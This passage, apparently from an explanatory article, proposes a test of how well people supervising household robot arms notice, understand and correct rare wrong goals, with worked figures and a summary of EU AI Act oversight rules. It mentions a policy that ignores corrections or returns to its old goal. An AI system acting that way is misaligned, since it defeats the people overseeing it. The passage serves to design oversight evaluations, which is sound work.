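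A better test for robots with learned goals would hide a few wrong goals in long stretches of normal work. Participants would supervise several robots while doing the other tasks they would have at work or at home. They would know that a robot might go wrong, but not when or how. For safety, the phone would be a dummy, and a separate mechanism would stop the arm just above the water and record a miss.

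The wrong goals should come from the policy itself. If the arm replays a recorded reach for the phone, it can't respond to a correction. Secretly changing the instruction from "plate" to "phone" isn't realistic either, because the person could fix the error by repeating the original instruction. It would be better to find an arrangement of objects in which the policy goes for the phone despite a correct instruction, and to use it only rarely.

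The experimenters would then score four steps separately:

1. **Noticing.** The share of wrong goals to which the person reacts before harm occurs, along with the number of times they stop a robot that is doing well. Together, these figures give sensitivity and criterion.
2. **Understanding.** The share of noticed errors for which the person can name the object the robot was pursuing. The experimenters should ask only after the person has reacted, because an earlier question would draw attention to the error.
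3. **Correcting.** The share of understood errors for which the person gives the right correction in time.
4. **The robot's response.** The share of right corrections after which the robot goes to the right object and finishes the task without returning to the old goal.

Suppose the four scores are 70%, 90%, 80% and 50%. The chance that a correction saves the phone is then

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 25%

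A display that made every noticed error clear would raise the share of errors corrected to only 28%, while a policy that followed 90% of right corrections would raise it to 45%. Stopping the arm requires only noticing the error, so using the stop button could prevent up to 70% of accidents. A single overall score would not show these differences.

Testing at realistic fault rates takes a long time but is feasible. Suppose 20 people each supervise three arms for a four-hour shift, and each arm handles a plate every seven seconds and pursues a wrong goal on one plate in 1,000. Each person would encounter about six wrong goals, and the group about 120. If they caught 70% of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, or somewhat more because some people are more attentive than others.

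A home trial would take longer. An arm that clears 30 plates an evening goes wrong about once a month, so 20 households would need about six months to produce a similar number of errors. Manufacturers could first use short laboratory tests to discard poor interfaces, then run the long trial with only the most promising ones. If they ran the short tests at two fault rates, they could also see how quickly misses rise as faults become rarer.

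### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override the system or stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Whether a household robot counts as high-risk depends partly on the product safety rules that apply to it.

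These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, partly because the technical standards for complying were not ready.

Article 14 covers much the same steps as the proposed test, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require trials with rare, unannounced goal errors. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but it doesn't prescribe how often faults should occur in those tests. A manufacturer could therefore measure how many faults people catch in a half-hour session with a fault on every second plate.
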